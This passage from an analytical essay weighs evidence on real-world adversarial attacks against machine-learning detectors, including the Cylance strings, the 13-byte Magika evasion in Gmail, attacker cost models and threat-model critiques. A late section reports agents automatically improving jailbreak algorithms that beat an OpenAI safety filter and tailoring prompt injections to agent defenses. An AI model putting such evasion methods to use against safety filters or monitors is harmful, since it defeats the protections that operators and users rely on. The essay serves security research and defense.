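None of these accounts of the Cylance attack describes an algorithm that searched for the most effective strings, although people often cite it as a real-world adversarial attack. The researchers learned a lot about the model, used that knowledge to make a very good guess (level 2), and then tested it. Raff and colleagues call the attack a rediscovery of the good-word attack on spam filters. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of knowing the model than for the value of optimization.

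The Cylance bypass also complicates the argument that ordinary criminals lack the skill for such attacks, because only one person has to analyze the model and everyone else can copy the strings. These accounts show no sign that criminals copied them, and PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* reports that MITRE's ATLAS catalog lists the case as an exercise.

### Copying a model that stays on the server

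An attacker without the original model can sometimes get much the same advantage by copying it. The researchers who copied Proofpoint's spam filter trained their copy on metadata that the product added to emails. Raff and colleagues describe the researchers' evasion of the original filter as a transfer attack, which would normally put it at level 5, but they don't explain how the researchers searched for changes to the emails.

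Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the researchers had not attacked several other parts of Proofpoint's detection system. This assessment relies on Proofpoint's own response to the discovery, and the company had an interest in reassuring its customers. But it is plausible, since other components could still block a message that gets past one of them.

Their broader argument against copying models is less convincing here. They say that building a model would be easier than stealing one, and that a thief always remains behind the owner. This reasoning makes sense for a company that wants to compete with the owner, but a spammer doesn't need a copy as accurate as the original. The copy only has to show which changes are likely to help evade detection.

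How often such changes also work on the original matters more. Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 evaluation by Luke Richards and colleagues in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who had the target model. A 33% success rate might satisfy a spammer who sends a million messages, but it would be a serious problem for a spy with one chance to deliver a file.

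An optimized attack worked in a test by Microsoft's own security team, which set out to disrupt an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* reports that the team used the target model and its data to compute adversarial examples offline, checked them through an exposed interface, and then used them successfully against the running service. But an outsider would first have had to obtain the model and the data, and someone with that much access to a company's systems can often do damage in simpler ways.

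### Thirteen bytes and Gmail

The most direct challenge to the slogan comes from inside Google. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) quote it and agree that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradients. But they argue that an attacker targeting Gmail should have preferred an optimized attack to simpler changes.

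Gmail handles too many attachments to run its most thorough malware scanners on all of them. It first checks each file for signs of known malware. It then identifies the file's type, partly with a neural network called Magika, and sends the file to a specialized scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the PDF goes to the wrong scanner. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which would be much harder.

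Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same version, so the researchers had perfect knowledge of this component. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end.

Changing bytes at random would break many files, so the researchers identified bytes they could change safely, such as those in comments and section names, and used gradients to choose among them. They adapted an algorithm that other researchers had developed to compute jailbreaks, inputs that get language models to do what their developers trained them to refuse.

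| Target and attacker's position | Bytes changed | Files misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Published model, any byte may change | 5 | 90% |
| Published model, file must still work | 13 | 90% |
| Retrained model, attack computed on one substitute | 10 | 35% |
| Model with Google's new defense, many substitutes | 50 | 20% |

The test without restrictions used 1,130 files of 113 types. The test with working files covered seven common formats, including PDF and Word documents. In that second test, the attack always succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes.

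These percentages measure how often the attack misled Magika, not how often malware got through Gmail. The researchers demonstrated the optimized attack on the whole Gmail system with one malicious PDF, and they needed several simple tricks to make it work. They chose a file that popular antivirus products already missed, so that the first check would not catch it. They also evaded older tools for identifying file types, and removed ".pdf" from the file's name because Gmail appeared to send anything with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail then delivered the file to another of their accounts, and it opened normally on a computer running Ubuntu. On other systems, the victim might have to restore the ending first.

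The attacker also may not have needed gradients. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that malware authors have little reason to keep the number of changed bytes small. They also say that most common formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless bytes near the beginning of the file. An attacker could fill that space with material typical of a different format and see whether Magika misidentified the file. The main experiments don't compare the optimized attack with this simpler method, but they show that the optimized attack was reliable and took few resources for anyone who could adapt published code, which may be reason enough to use it.

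Google responded by making the model in Gmail different from the published one. The researchers chose to scramble each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of the encryption standard AES, which adds less than a microsecond per file. Retraining the model was not enough, because an attacker could train several substitutes and look for changes that fooled all of them. Training on adversarial examples reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, or to below 90% for stronger protection. Scrambling doesn't stop an attacker who steals the key or can send Gmail enough test files, but the published model is no longer much help to attackers.

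The team had Gmail's permission and sent malware only to its own accounts, so this was an exercise too. It took place well after 2022, and Google had made Magika public in the meantime, so the study can't show that earlier attackers had the same opportunity and didn't use it.

### Computed protection for ordinary people

Some people outside research have used optimized changes without knowing the mathematics. In 2020, Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a free program for people who don't want face recognition companies to identify them. Before the user posts photographs online, Fawkes computes small changes to each one, so that a model trained on them learns a distorted version of the user's face. The model should then fail to recognize the user in an unaltered photograph.

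Fawkes is an optimized form of poisoning, because an algorithm searches for changes to a photo that shift a substitute model's representation of the face as far as possible. The users aren't criminals, so their use of the program doesn't count as an incident. But they have a real interest in the result, unlike a research team that only wants to know whether a method works. Fawkes shows that the difficulty of computing gradients does little to stop people from using an optimized attack once someone has built the computation into a simple program.

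Fawkes users have to commit to a change when they post a photograph, but the company can keep the photograph and train a better model on it years later. Spammers don't have this weakness, because they can send a different message the next day if one fails. Raff and colleagues argue that poisoning is often ineffective, even in tests that favor the attacker, and cite a 2022 evaluation by Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues.

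### Incidents and exercises in MITRE's catalog

MITRE's catalog, which held 15 case studies in October 2021 (MITRE, 2021), offers a way to check whether these examples are typical. The table covers seven of them to illustrate the range of cases, not to count the whole catalog. The last column gives Raff and colleagues' reasons for doubting that a case showed a serious real-world risk of adversarial machine learning.

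| Case | Kind | Level of effort | Objection by Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay chatbot | Incident | 1, perhaps 3 | Left out because people did everything by hand |
| Chinese tax fraud | Incident | 2, perhaps 3 | Measures outside machine learning could largely have prevented it |
| Clearview AI's exposed code and data | Exposure, no known attack | None | Outsiders reported it and the company fixed it |
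| Cylance | Exercise | 2, after reverse engineering | Outsiders reported it and the company fixed it |
| Proofpoint | Exercise | Probably 5 | Same, and it would not have met a real attacker's goals |
| Copying of translation services | Exercise | Model theft, not evasion | Academic setting, with little for a real attacker to gain |
| Microsoft Azure | Exercise | 5 | Not among their cases |

Both incidents used simple methods, and both attacks that probably used gradients were exercises. This fits the slogan, but seven cases are too few to estimate a percentage, especially since researchers, unlike criminals, publish their successes.

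Raff and colleagues discuss eight cases, five of which are in the table. Two of the others are academic demonstrations. In one, a printed patch on a hat confuses face recognition, and in the other, a computed sound makes a voice recognition system accept the wrong speaker. Raff and colleagues point out that wearing a strange sticker to avoid recognition may attract more attention. The voice attack seemed to require a room of known size and a fixed distance to the microphone. The last case, which required no machine learning on either side, is Google's 2011 accusation that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, copied its results, which Microsoft denied.

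Of the eight cases, only the tax fraud was a crime against a working system. It also caused the largest loss, $77 million, which a MITRE fact sheet cites as an example of an "adversarial attack". A reader could easily take this to mean an optimized attack, but the fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes.

The case of the man who wore wigs to defraud an unemployment program was added to the catalog later and is even further from an optimized attack. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), he put photographs of himself in a wig on forged driver's licenses and submitted matching selfies. The face recognition software correctly found that the two pictures showed the same person, but the check on whether the license was real failed. Of at least 180 false claims, dozens succeeded. MITRE puts the proceeds at $3.4 million or more, while NIST quotes a figure of $2.5 million from prosecutors.

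### What the successful attacks had in common

In most of the successful exercises, the attackers had the model itself. Chrome and Cylance shipped their models to every customer, Google published Magika, and Microsoft's team had the Azure model. Attackers can test a private copy without alerting anyone, and whatever works on that copy should work on all the others. The researchers who attacked Proofpoint got part of this advantage by training a copy of its model. Drawing on their own cases, Raff and colleagues similarly think robust models are most useful when an intruder has already stolen a company's data, or when the company has to ship the model to users who can take it apart.

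A bypass also has to last long enough to be worth the work of finding it. The Cylance strings took a week to find and worked on many different programs, but Cylance released a fix three days after they became public. A criminal who kept them secret might have used them for much longer. Publication made little difference at Chrome, where Miao and colleagues found that the method from 2016 still worked on the old filter, which was still in use when they published in 2023.

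Finally, the system must have few other defenses, because each one reduces what an attacker gains from defeating the model. A phishing page that gets past Chrome's classifiers can still end up on Google's list of phishing addresses, so it may survive only until somebody reports it. Gmail's other checks forced Nasr and colleagues to choose their malware carefully and rename the file.

Chrome's old filter came closest to meeting all three conditions. Phishers had the model on their own computers, the bypass worked for years, and adding hidden text had no downside. Cloaking didn't help, because the filter examined the same page the victim saw. But of the 135 phishing pages that Miao and colleagues collected, only 20 needed any changes to get past the filter. It already let the other 115 through, so the phishers behind those pages would have gained nothing by spending weeks recovering its rules.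 The researchers had chosen pages that the new classifier could detect, so the proportion may differ for phishing in general.

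## Why would an attacker choose the cheaper method?

Criminals who attack filters for money have to earn back what they spend. An optimized attack may get past a detector more often than a blurred logo does, but it usually costs more to build. The extra successes have to earn back that added cost before defenders learn to recognize the attack. This could explain why most recorded attacks use simple tricks, even if optimized attacks work better. But the argument depends on costs that outsiders can rarely check, and it doesn't apply to every attacker.

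### Four layers between a spammer and an audience

Beating a content model is often worth less than it seems, because the model is only one of several defenses. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, describe four layers that Facebook uses against spam. Suppose that a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with a link and has altered the picture so that the nudity detector will misread it. The post has to get through all four layers:

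1. Automation: Facebook checks whether a script or bot is acting. If the spammer posts by script, the attempt may end here, before any model examines the picture. This layer also stops programs that send many test images in a short time.
2. Access: posting requires an account, so Facebook checks whether the spammer obtained it legitimately. Most malicious activity comes from fake or stolen accounts.
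3. Activity: Facebook looks at how fast the account acts, what mix of actions it takes and how it interacts with other users.
4. Application: a model finally judges the picture itself. Most of the deep learning models that researchers attack, such as detectors of nudity and hate speech, belong in this layer.

The altered picture helps the spammer only in the application layer. The spammer could get through the other layers by posting slowly and by hand from an established account, as an ordinary user would. But very few people buy fake Ray-Bans because of a single post, so the spammer needs a lot of posts. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that careful, low-volume spam is harder to detect, but they expect it to be rare because it takes so much effort. They infer this from the economics and don't give figures for how much spam each layer stops.

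A spammer whose post disappears can't tell whether to change the picture, the account or the posting speed. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit instead of a ban. Facebook may respond by banning the user, removing the post, showing a CAPTCHA or waiting, and its response to the same post can vary.

Facebook has also deliberately misled attackers. According to Stein and colleagues, it hid messages from a suspected phishing account from everyone except that account. A phisher who checked from the account would think the messages had arrived. Relying on the same check would be even worse for an automated search, which would record failures as successes and base later attempts on them.

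Stein and colleagues tried to make attacks unprofitable by shortening the time an attack worked and lengthening the time an attacker needed to adapt. They preferred to detect features that were expensive to change, such as internet addresses, over those that were easy to change, such as wording. They also valued speed over accuracy. In their view, wrongly flagging 2% today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than wrongly flagging 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. In one example, their system detected a phishing campaign in the eighth hour and responded immediately. An attacker who had spent months on a tool would have had little time to recover the cost.

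### The Sophos exchange

Staff at Sophos made a similar argument about malware in their July 2022 Twitter discussion with Battista Biggio, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the company's AI team, said that real malware detectors have many components, unlike the simple detector that researchers imagine. When Biggio replied that an automated search could still find blind spots, Konstantin Berlin, the head of the team, asked why Sophos should prioritize this attack when so many other, more common attacks already got past detectors.

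Berlin then said that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces a diverse set of attacks "with no obvious watermarks", meaning traits that all of its output shares, rather than finding the best change to a file. If a tool disguises every file the same way, an analyst who has seen a few of them can write a rule that catches the rest, however well they fool the machine learning model. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if someone used them at scale. The attacker would then have to rewrite the program that generates the files, and machine learning wouldn't help with that.

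Biggio answered that it depends on the attack, because some of the changes are also common in legitimate software. A rule against them would presumably cause false alarms. He added that researchers had wanted to show that models reading a file's raw bytes were much less secure than people assumed, and that defenses should make attacks harder. They had never set out to bypass a complete antivirus product.

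Nobody tested Berlin's bet, and Sophos has a commercial interest in sounding confident. But Apruzzese and colleagues point out that Berlin was talking about attacks at scale, while many research papers imagine a subtle attacker, so the two sides partly had different attackers in mind. Sophos could look for a watermark across the million files a criminal sends, but it would have almost nothing to compare if a spy sent only one.

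### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how these costs affect the choice. Suppose that each successful attack pays $10. A simple trick costs $200 to build and works 2% of the time, so it earns an average of 20 cents per attempt. An optimized tool costs $20,000 and works 6% of the time, so it earns 60 cents per attempt. The tool has to recover an extra $19,800 at 40 cents per attempt. In general, the number of attempts at which the two methods earn the same is

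N = (C_tool − C_trick) / (v × (p_tool − p_trick))

where C is the cost of building each method, p is its success rate and v is the value of a success. Here N is 19,800 / (10 × 0.04), or 49,500.

| Attempts before defenders block the pattern | Profit from trick | Profit from $20,000 tool | Profit from $1,000 tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $200 | −$18,800 | $200 |
| 10,000 | $1,800 | −$14,000 | $5,000 |
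| 49,500 | $9,700 | $9,700 | $28,700 |
| 100,000 | $19,800 | $40,000 | $59,000 |

If defenders block the pattern after 10,000 attempts, the attacker earns $1,800 with the trick and loses $14,000 with the tool, even though the tool works three times as often. If the tool costs only $1,000 to build, it earns more than the trick after 2,000 attempts. The attacker's choice depends on the tool's success rate, its price, and how long it keeps working.

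The success rates have to cover the whole system, not just the model. Suppose the other layers of a site like Facebook stop 90% of a spammer's posts, whatever the picture looks like. A trick that fools the content model 20% of the time then succeeds 2% of the time overall, and a tool that fools it 60% of the time succeeds 6% of the time. Even a perfect tool would succeed only 10% of the time, so a tool with a reported 100% success rate against a model may have only modest commercial value.

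Berlin's point about watermarks matters most after the attacker is first blocked. An attacker who relies on tricks can invent another for $200 and make another $1,800 in profit. If the $20,000 tool can switch to a new pattern for free, it earns $6,000 each round, and its total profit passes that of the tricks in the fifth round. If the attacker has to rebuild the tool from scratch after each block, they lose $14,000 every round and never catch up.

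### Exploits that stay in use for years

Real prices for evasion tools are hard to find, but researchers have tested the same reasoning on a related decision. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, and criminals have to decide when to stop using an old one and pay for a new one. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, give the expected value of an exploit as

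value = n × r − c

where n is the number of computers it still works on, r is the revenue from each and c is the cost of developing and delivering it. As people update their software, n falls. A work-averse attacker builds a new exploit only when its value, after subtracting the cost, is higher than what the old one can still earn.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, extended this to predict how long an attacker will wait:

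T = (1/δ) × log(C/r − ΔN × δ/(λ + δ))

Here C is the cost of the new exploit and ΔN is the number of additional computers it would reach. The patching rate is λ, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. A higher C lengthens the wait, and a higher ΔN shortens it. A second exploit for the same version of a program reaches hardly any new computers, so the model predicts that mass attackers will rarely build one.

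Both studies used about three years of attack records, up to 2012, from more than a million computers running products from the security company Symantec. The researchers compared pairs of attacks on the same computer to see whether the later one used the same flaw. The records mostly fit the model. Later attacks became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one after about 800 days. After 1,000 days, about 20% of later attacks still used the same flaw.

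The clearest exception to the model still supports the argument that attackers avoid extra effort. Attackers used exploits for two different flaws in Internet Explorer 7, although the model predicts that one would be enough. When the researchers compared publicly available code for the two exploits, they found that one was essentially a rearranged copy of the other with different variable names. The second exploit took almost no work to make, and it improved the attackers' odds because neither exploit was reliable.

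Attackers also seem to have turned to new flaws faster when their old exploits stopped working sooner. The median wait for an attack on a new flaw was 454 days for browser plug-ins, 214 for Internet Explorer and 117 for server software. Allodi and Massacci expected this order because administrators update servers regularly, while users seldom updated plug-ins at the time. But they had no direct data on update rates, and the difference between servers and Internet Explorer was weakly significant.

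Other explanations could produce the same pattern. Allodi and colleagues consider whether few people can write good exploits, or whether criminals have trouble finding suppliers. They doubt the first because many sellers compete in underground markets. Their model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers were attacked, so attackers' behavior depends largely on other factors. The records also include only attacks that Symantec's products recognized, so they omit new exploits that went undetected, just as a phishing detector's queue would omit optimized attacks that succeeded.

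This model also conflicts somewhat with Berlin's argument. Allodi and colleagues assume that disguising malware to keep an old exploit working takes very little work, because packers can do it automatically in minutes. Berlin considers varied disguises the part that takes the most work. Both can be right if ordinary packers are easy to use and good enough, while a new machine-learning tool has to be made equally varied from scratch. But Allodi and colleagues say their model would need revising if defenders could recognize every variant of an attack. The study is therefore good evidence that mass attackers avoid unnecessary work, but weaker evidence of how much work it takes to evade a classifier.

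### Where the argument fails

The break-even point depends on the value of each success as well as the number of attempts. In the example, the $20,000 tool is more profitable once the number of attempts multiplied by the value of a success exceeds $495,000. A spammer who earns $10 per success needs more than 49,500 attempts to pass that threshold, while a thief who earns $100,000 per success needs five. The economic argument for the cheaper method is therefore weakest for attackers with a few very valuable targets, who also give defenders the fewest examples to learn from.

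Allodi and colleagues' model excludes groups that study a particular victim, find a flaw nobody else knows about and tailor the whole attack to it. These groups account for only a small fraction of attacks but can cause a large fraction of the harm. Some ordinary criminals don't fit the pattern of slow updates either. Allodi and colleagues cite research on thieves who quickly update their small set of exploits against chip-and-PIN payment cards, which they need physical access to attack.

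State attackers may not care about profit, but they still have budgets, and Apruzzese and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume by default that a state has unlimited resources. A state agency that can get past a filter with a renamed file has no reason to compute gradients. But if the simple method might fail and alert the target, the agency could sensibly spend a lot for a slightly better chance of success. Allodi and Massacci think a general model of such dedicated attackers is hard to build, because nobody can predict their motives and there is little data to test it. We can therefore infer very little about espionage from the scarcity of optimized attacks in spam and phishing.

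Reusable tools also weaken the argument, because the person who pays to develop an attack may not be the person who uses it. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) distinguishes "commodified" attacks, which are obtained ready-made, from "tailored" ones, which attackers adapt to a particular target. In the example, a developer could recover the $20,000 by selling the tool to 20 criminals for $1,000 each. At that price, each buyer would do better with the tool than with the trick after 2,000 attempts. Published research can lower the development cost further. The team that attacked Gmail's file-type model, for example, adapted an existing algorithm.

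But if all 20 buyers produce the same pattern, it stops working for all of them at once. If defenders block it after 10,000 attempts in total, each buyer gets only 500 attempts, earns $300 and loses $700. Selling the tool pays off only if it gives each customer a different pattern, which raises the engineering problem that Berlin described again. The underground packing services that offered a warranty were at least selling something close to a separate disguise for each customer, since a warranty is of little use if the disguise stops working when the next customer uses it.

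Finally, simple tricks can stop working. Suppose better filters cut the trick's success rate from 2% to 0.1%. The trick now loses $100 over 10,000 attempts, but the $20,000 tool still loses $14,000. The attacker would do better with another cheap trick or an easier target. Image spammers and the phishers on Facebook did roughly this, although the phishers' hijacked computers presumably cost more than misspelling a word. After a trick fails, an optimized attack is attractive only if the attacker has run out of cheaper alternatives and can earn enough to pay for the tool.

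### Are AI agents making the tool cheaper?

AI agents that write and test code could change this calculation, even if they make simple tricks cheaper too. Suppose they cut both costs in the example by 90%, to $20 for the trick and $2,000 for the tool. The difference falls from $19,800 to $1,980, so the tool becomes more profitable after 4,950 attempts instead of 49,500. Over 10,000 attempts, the attacker nets $4,000 with the tool and $1,980 with the trick. Allodi and colleagues note that when a new attack costs nothing, the attacker in their model becomes the traditional "all-powerful" one, who exploits every flaw.

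*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break published defenses against adversarial images without human help. It includes 51 defense implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent was given the defense's code and had to keep its changes to the images within a norm bound. It succeeded if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its original level. The table combines results from the preprint and the later, published version.

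| Agent | Research defenses broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

According to the preprint, trying to break one defense costs between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At the lowest price and a 13% success rate, each research defense broken costs about $4. A human expert would charge far more, but the $4 excludes the work of designing the agent and getting each defense to run. Existing general-purpose coding agents had broken none of the defenses. No model broke any of the 16 defenses that used an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Companies also run old code, so this problem could matter outside the laboratory.

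Newer agents can improve the attack methods themselves. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents more than 30 published algorithms for attacking language models and let them develop better ones. Against an OpenAI safety filter, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of harmful test queries, compared with 48% for the best earlier one. Against a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads), the success rate rose from 82% to 100%. Agents that started without the published algorithms did much worse. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods, but that is skilled work that an attacker would otherwise have to pay for.

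These attacks required perfect knowledge of the model, which few criminals have when the target runs on a company's server. *AutoDojo* (2026) comes closer to the problem of staying ahead of a defense because it automatically tailors prompt injections to the defense it faces. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five defenses had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, but the tailored attacks succeeded more often against four of them. But *APEX* (2026), which proposes its own defense, found that AutoDojo improved little on the original attacks against an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It warns that this finding applies only to that combination of attack and model.

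All of these studies are exercises, and they mostly measure the cost of finding an attack that works. Berlin thought finding one was already cheap. The studies don't measure whether agents can produce thousands of attacks without a common watermark, or obtain accounts that Facebook trusts. Agents that write software well could plausibly help produce those attacks, so Berlin's 2022 estimate may not hold.

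Defenders can use agents too, for example to find watermarks faster. If they block each pattern after 1,000 attempts instead of 10,000, an attacker loses $1,400 on the $2,000 tool but still earns $180 from the $20 trick.

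## What does the evidence mean for threat models in robustness research?

Robustness research tries to build models that attackers can't easily fool. A typical paper tests its defense against an attacker who knows everything about the model but may change each input only within a norm bound. Few of the spammers, phishers and malware authors on record had that knowledge, and none had to respect that limit. A defense can therefore pass the standard test and still miss a blurred logo. This is a problem if the research is supposed to protect deployed systems, but less of one if the aim is to learn how models work.

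### Attackers who don't have to be subtle

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made the best-known early case against the standard test. It surveyed more than fifty papers on defenses and found that nearly all used the same rules, in which the attacker is given a random example from the data, such as a photograph, and may change it in any way that stays within the norm bound.

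Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes nobody could notice, and found no convincing case. A less visible change can help an attacker escape detection for longer or deny the attack afterwards. But an attacker who can't make the change invisible can usually make a visible one or start from a different input. Gilmer and colleagues therefore proposed classifying attackers by what each attacker has to preserve.

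| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given input | None found |
| The content of a given input | A pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An innocent appearance | A banned visitor in disguise, with guards watching |
| A payload | Spam that must advertise, or malware that must run |
| Nothing | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

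Viewers of a pirated match want to see the game, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Customers of pornographic advertisers on Chinese websites similarly tolerated noise and stickers in the ads.

Some popular examples of imperceptible attacks look weak compared with the attacker's other options. Many papers imagine someone altering a stop sign slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it, but that person could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Another paper proposed a license plate that traffic cameras misread. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a misreading would only send the photograph to a human reviewer, so a driver would do better with a spray meant to make the plate unreadable in any photograph.

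Attackers may not need to alter their inputs. They can submit ordinary ones and hope that the model gets some of them wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and many of the defenses they reviewed made it easier by lowering the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Phishers seem to have benefited from such errors, since Chrome's old filter missed most of the pages that researchers had collected for their attack on it.

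Gilmer and colleagues called their scenarios sketches and did not claim to understand every system they mentioned. They also wrote mainly about images.

### What 88 security papers tested

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for the same gap in later work on a wider range of systems. They analyzed the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against those attacks, that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021.

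| Feature of the paper | Share of 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Considered only deep learning | 89% |
| Ran its evaluation on images | 63% |
| Considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
| Experimented on a real system | 20% |
| Never mentioned cost | 27% |

The first two figures are less damning than they look. The commercial phishing detector that the same researchers studied was built from image classifiers, and Facebook uses deep learning to find nudity and hate speech. The last two are more serious, because a test on an isolated model can't show whether an attack would get past the rest of the system, and a paper that ignores cost can't show whether an attacker would bother with it. More than half of the papers tried to measure cost, but they often left out the attacker's time and expertise.

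Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper may be sound individually, and that the blind spots appear only when the papers are considered together. Their review leaves out machine learning conferences, so the percentages don't describe robustness research as a whole.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" recommends that a threat model cover every component of a system. For example, one of the 88 papers it reviews describes an attack on the step that shrinks a picture before it reaches the model. The attacker alters the picture so that the small version shows something different from the original. The attack succeeds even though the model labels the small version correctly, so a more robust model would not prevent it.

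They also want threat models to include costs. A system's designer would first estimate how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's likely gain with the attacker's expenses. Combining that likelihood with the possible damage gives the risk, which the designer can compare with the price of a countermeasure.

### How much access do outsiders have?

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what access their systems give to outsiders. Only 4.1% described a system where outsiders had the model and could submit inputs, which would allow evasion with perfect knowledge. The figure rose to 34.6% for systems where outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they had the model.

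The researchers also asked how many queries an outsider could send, and compared the answers with the needs of 11 published query attacks.

| Number of queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

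The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on a range of query limits that is rare in practice, since systems tend to allow either very few queries or unlimited queries. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on every system that allows more, which includes at least 24.1% of those in the survey. The table is therefore a good reason to develop attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, but it doesn't show that existing attacks are useless.

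The 4.1% figure also has limitations. It counts respondents, so a browser with a billion users would carry the same weight as an internal tool at a small company. The researchers recruited people through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and asked about the access respondents knew about. Someone who had hidden a model inside a product might well answer that outsiders couldn't get it. Google might once have said the same about the rules in Chrome's phishing filter.

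Grosse and colleagues found at least some systems open to each of the six kinds of attack they studied, including poisoning and model theft. Their complaint is that papers are often too generous to the attacker. For example, most of the poisoning papers they considered let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data, while only 6.6% of respondents said that outsiders could access theirs directly. (Attackers might still tamper with public data before a company collects it.)

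### Changing a file and changing its features

Research can also assume attackers have abilities they lack. A malware detector might judge a program by a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. Many papers assume the attacker can edit this list directly. A real attacker has to edit the program and accept whatever list results.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this difference. The problem space contains real objects, such as programs, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers that the model processes. A function φ maps an object z to its features x = φ(z). An attacker in the feature space looks for a change δ such that the model misclassifies x + δ. An attacker in the problem space has to produce a working object z′ whose features the model misclassifies.

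For images, changing the features is nearly the same as changing the input, because the attacker can trace the gradient back to individual pixels and change them. For software, no general method turns a list of features back into a program. Many lists match no working program, and others match several. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

Suppose that the gradient tells a malware author to add one particular function call. The author copies some code that contains it from a harmless app, but this code also makes two other calls and requests a permission. The new program has the features

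φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where δ is the change that the author wanted and η is everything else that came with it. These "side-effect features" may help the attack or ruin it, so the author has to test the finished program instead of relying on the calculation.

A realistic attack also has to meet four conditions:

- The attacker can actually make the change. Adding code to a program, for example, is often possible when removing it is not.
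- The object still does its job, so malware remains malicious.
- It looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It survives preprocessing, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

Some earlier attacks on Android malware detectors failed on these points. One attack added entries to the file where an app declares its permissions, but a defender could have removed them by checking which permissions the app used.

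These conditions make optimized attacks harder, but they don't rule them out. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that automatically transplants code from one Android app into another, and tested it using 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. It evaded both DREBIN, a well-known academic malware detector, and a version other researchers had hardened against such attacks. Each modified app took a few minutes on average to produce. They concluded that criminals could realistically offer this as a service, though they had no evidence that anyone did, and a commercial product would have had further defenses.

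Every program that evades a detector has a feature list that evades it, so a defense that blocked all evasive feature lists would also block all evasive programs. Blocking only the lists within a norm bound isn't enough, because malware authors can add as many harmless features as they like, which may put a program's list far outside the bound.

### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so a company needs to know how often it is attacked to tell whether a robust model is worthwhile. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a robust image classifier was a better choice than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers using the norm-bounded method from the test.

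Raff and colleagues offer a more general calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. An ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets other inputs wrong. The average costs per input are then

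ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A)cₙ + p·cₐ

robust model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z)cₙ + p(1 − A + z)cₐ

At the break-even point, the two are equal. Canceling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

p(A − z)cₐ = (1 − p)z·cₙ

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on ordinary inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that the company should accept:

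z = p·cₐ·A / ((1 − p)cₙ + p·cₐ)

(The simplified equation printed in the paper omits a z, but this result follows from the equation before it.)

If both kinds of error cost the same, the formula reduces to z = pA. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 48 points. The company should then prefer even a robust model that is wrong more often than right, unless it can protect itself more cheaply.

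Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models, but their own example shows how much this advice depends on cₐ, the cost of an error caused by an attacker. If a bank's model mistakenly approves a bad loan, the bank may recover the money from the customer or through the courts. But a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad, which can make the error far more expensive.

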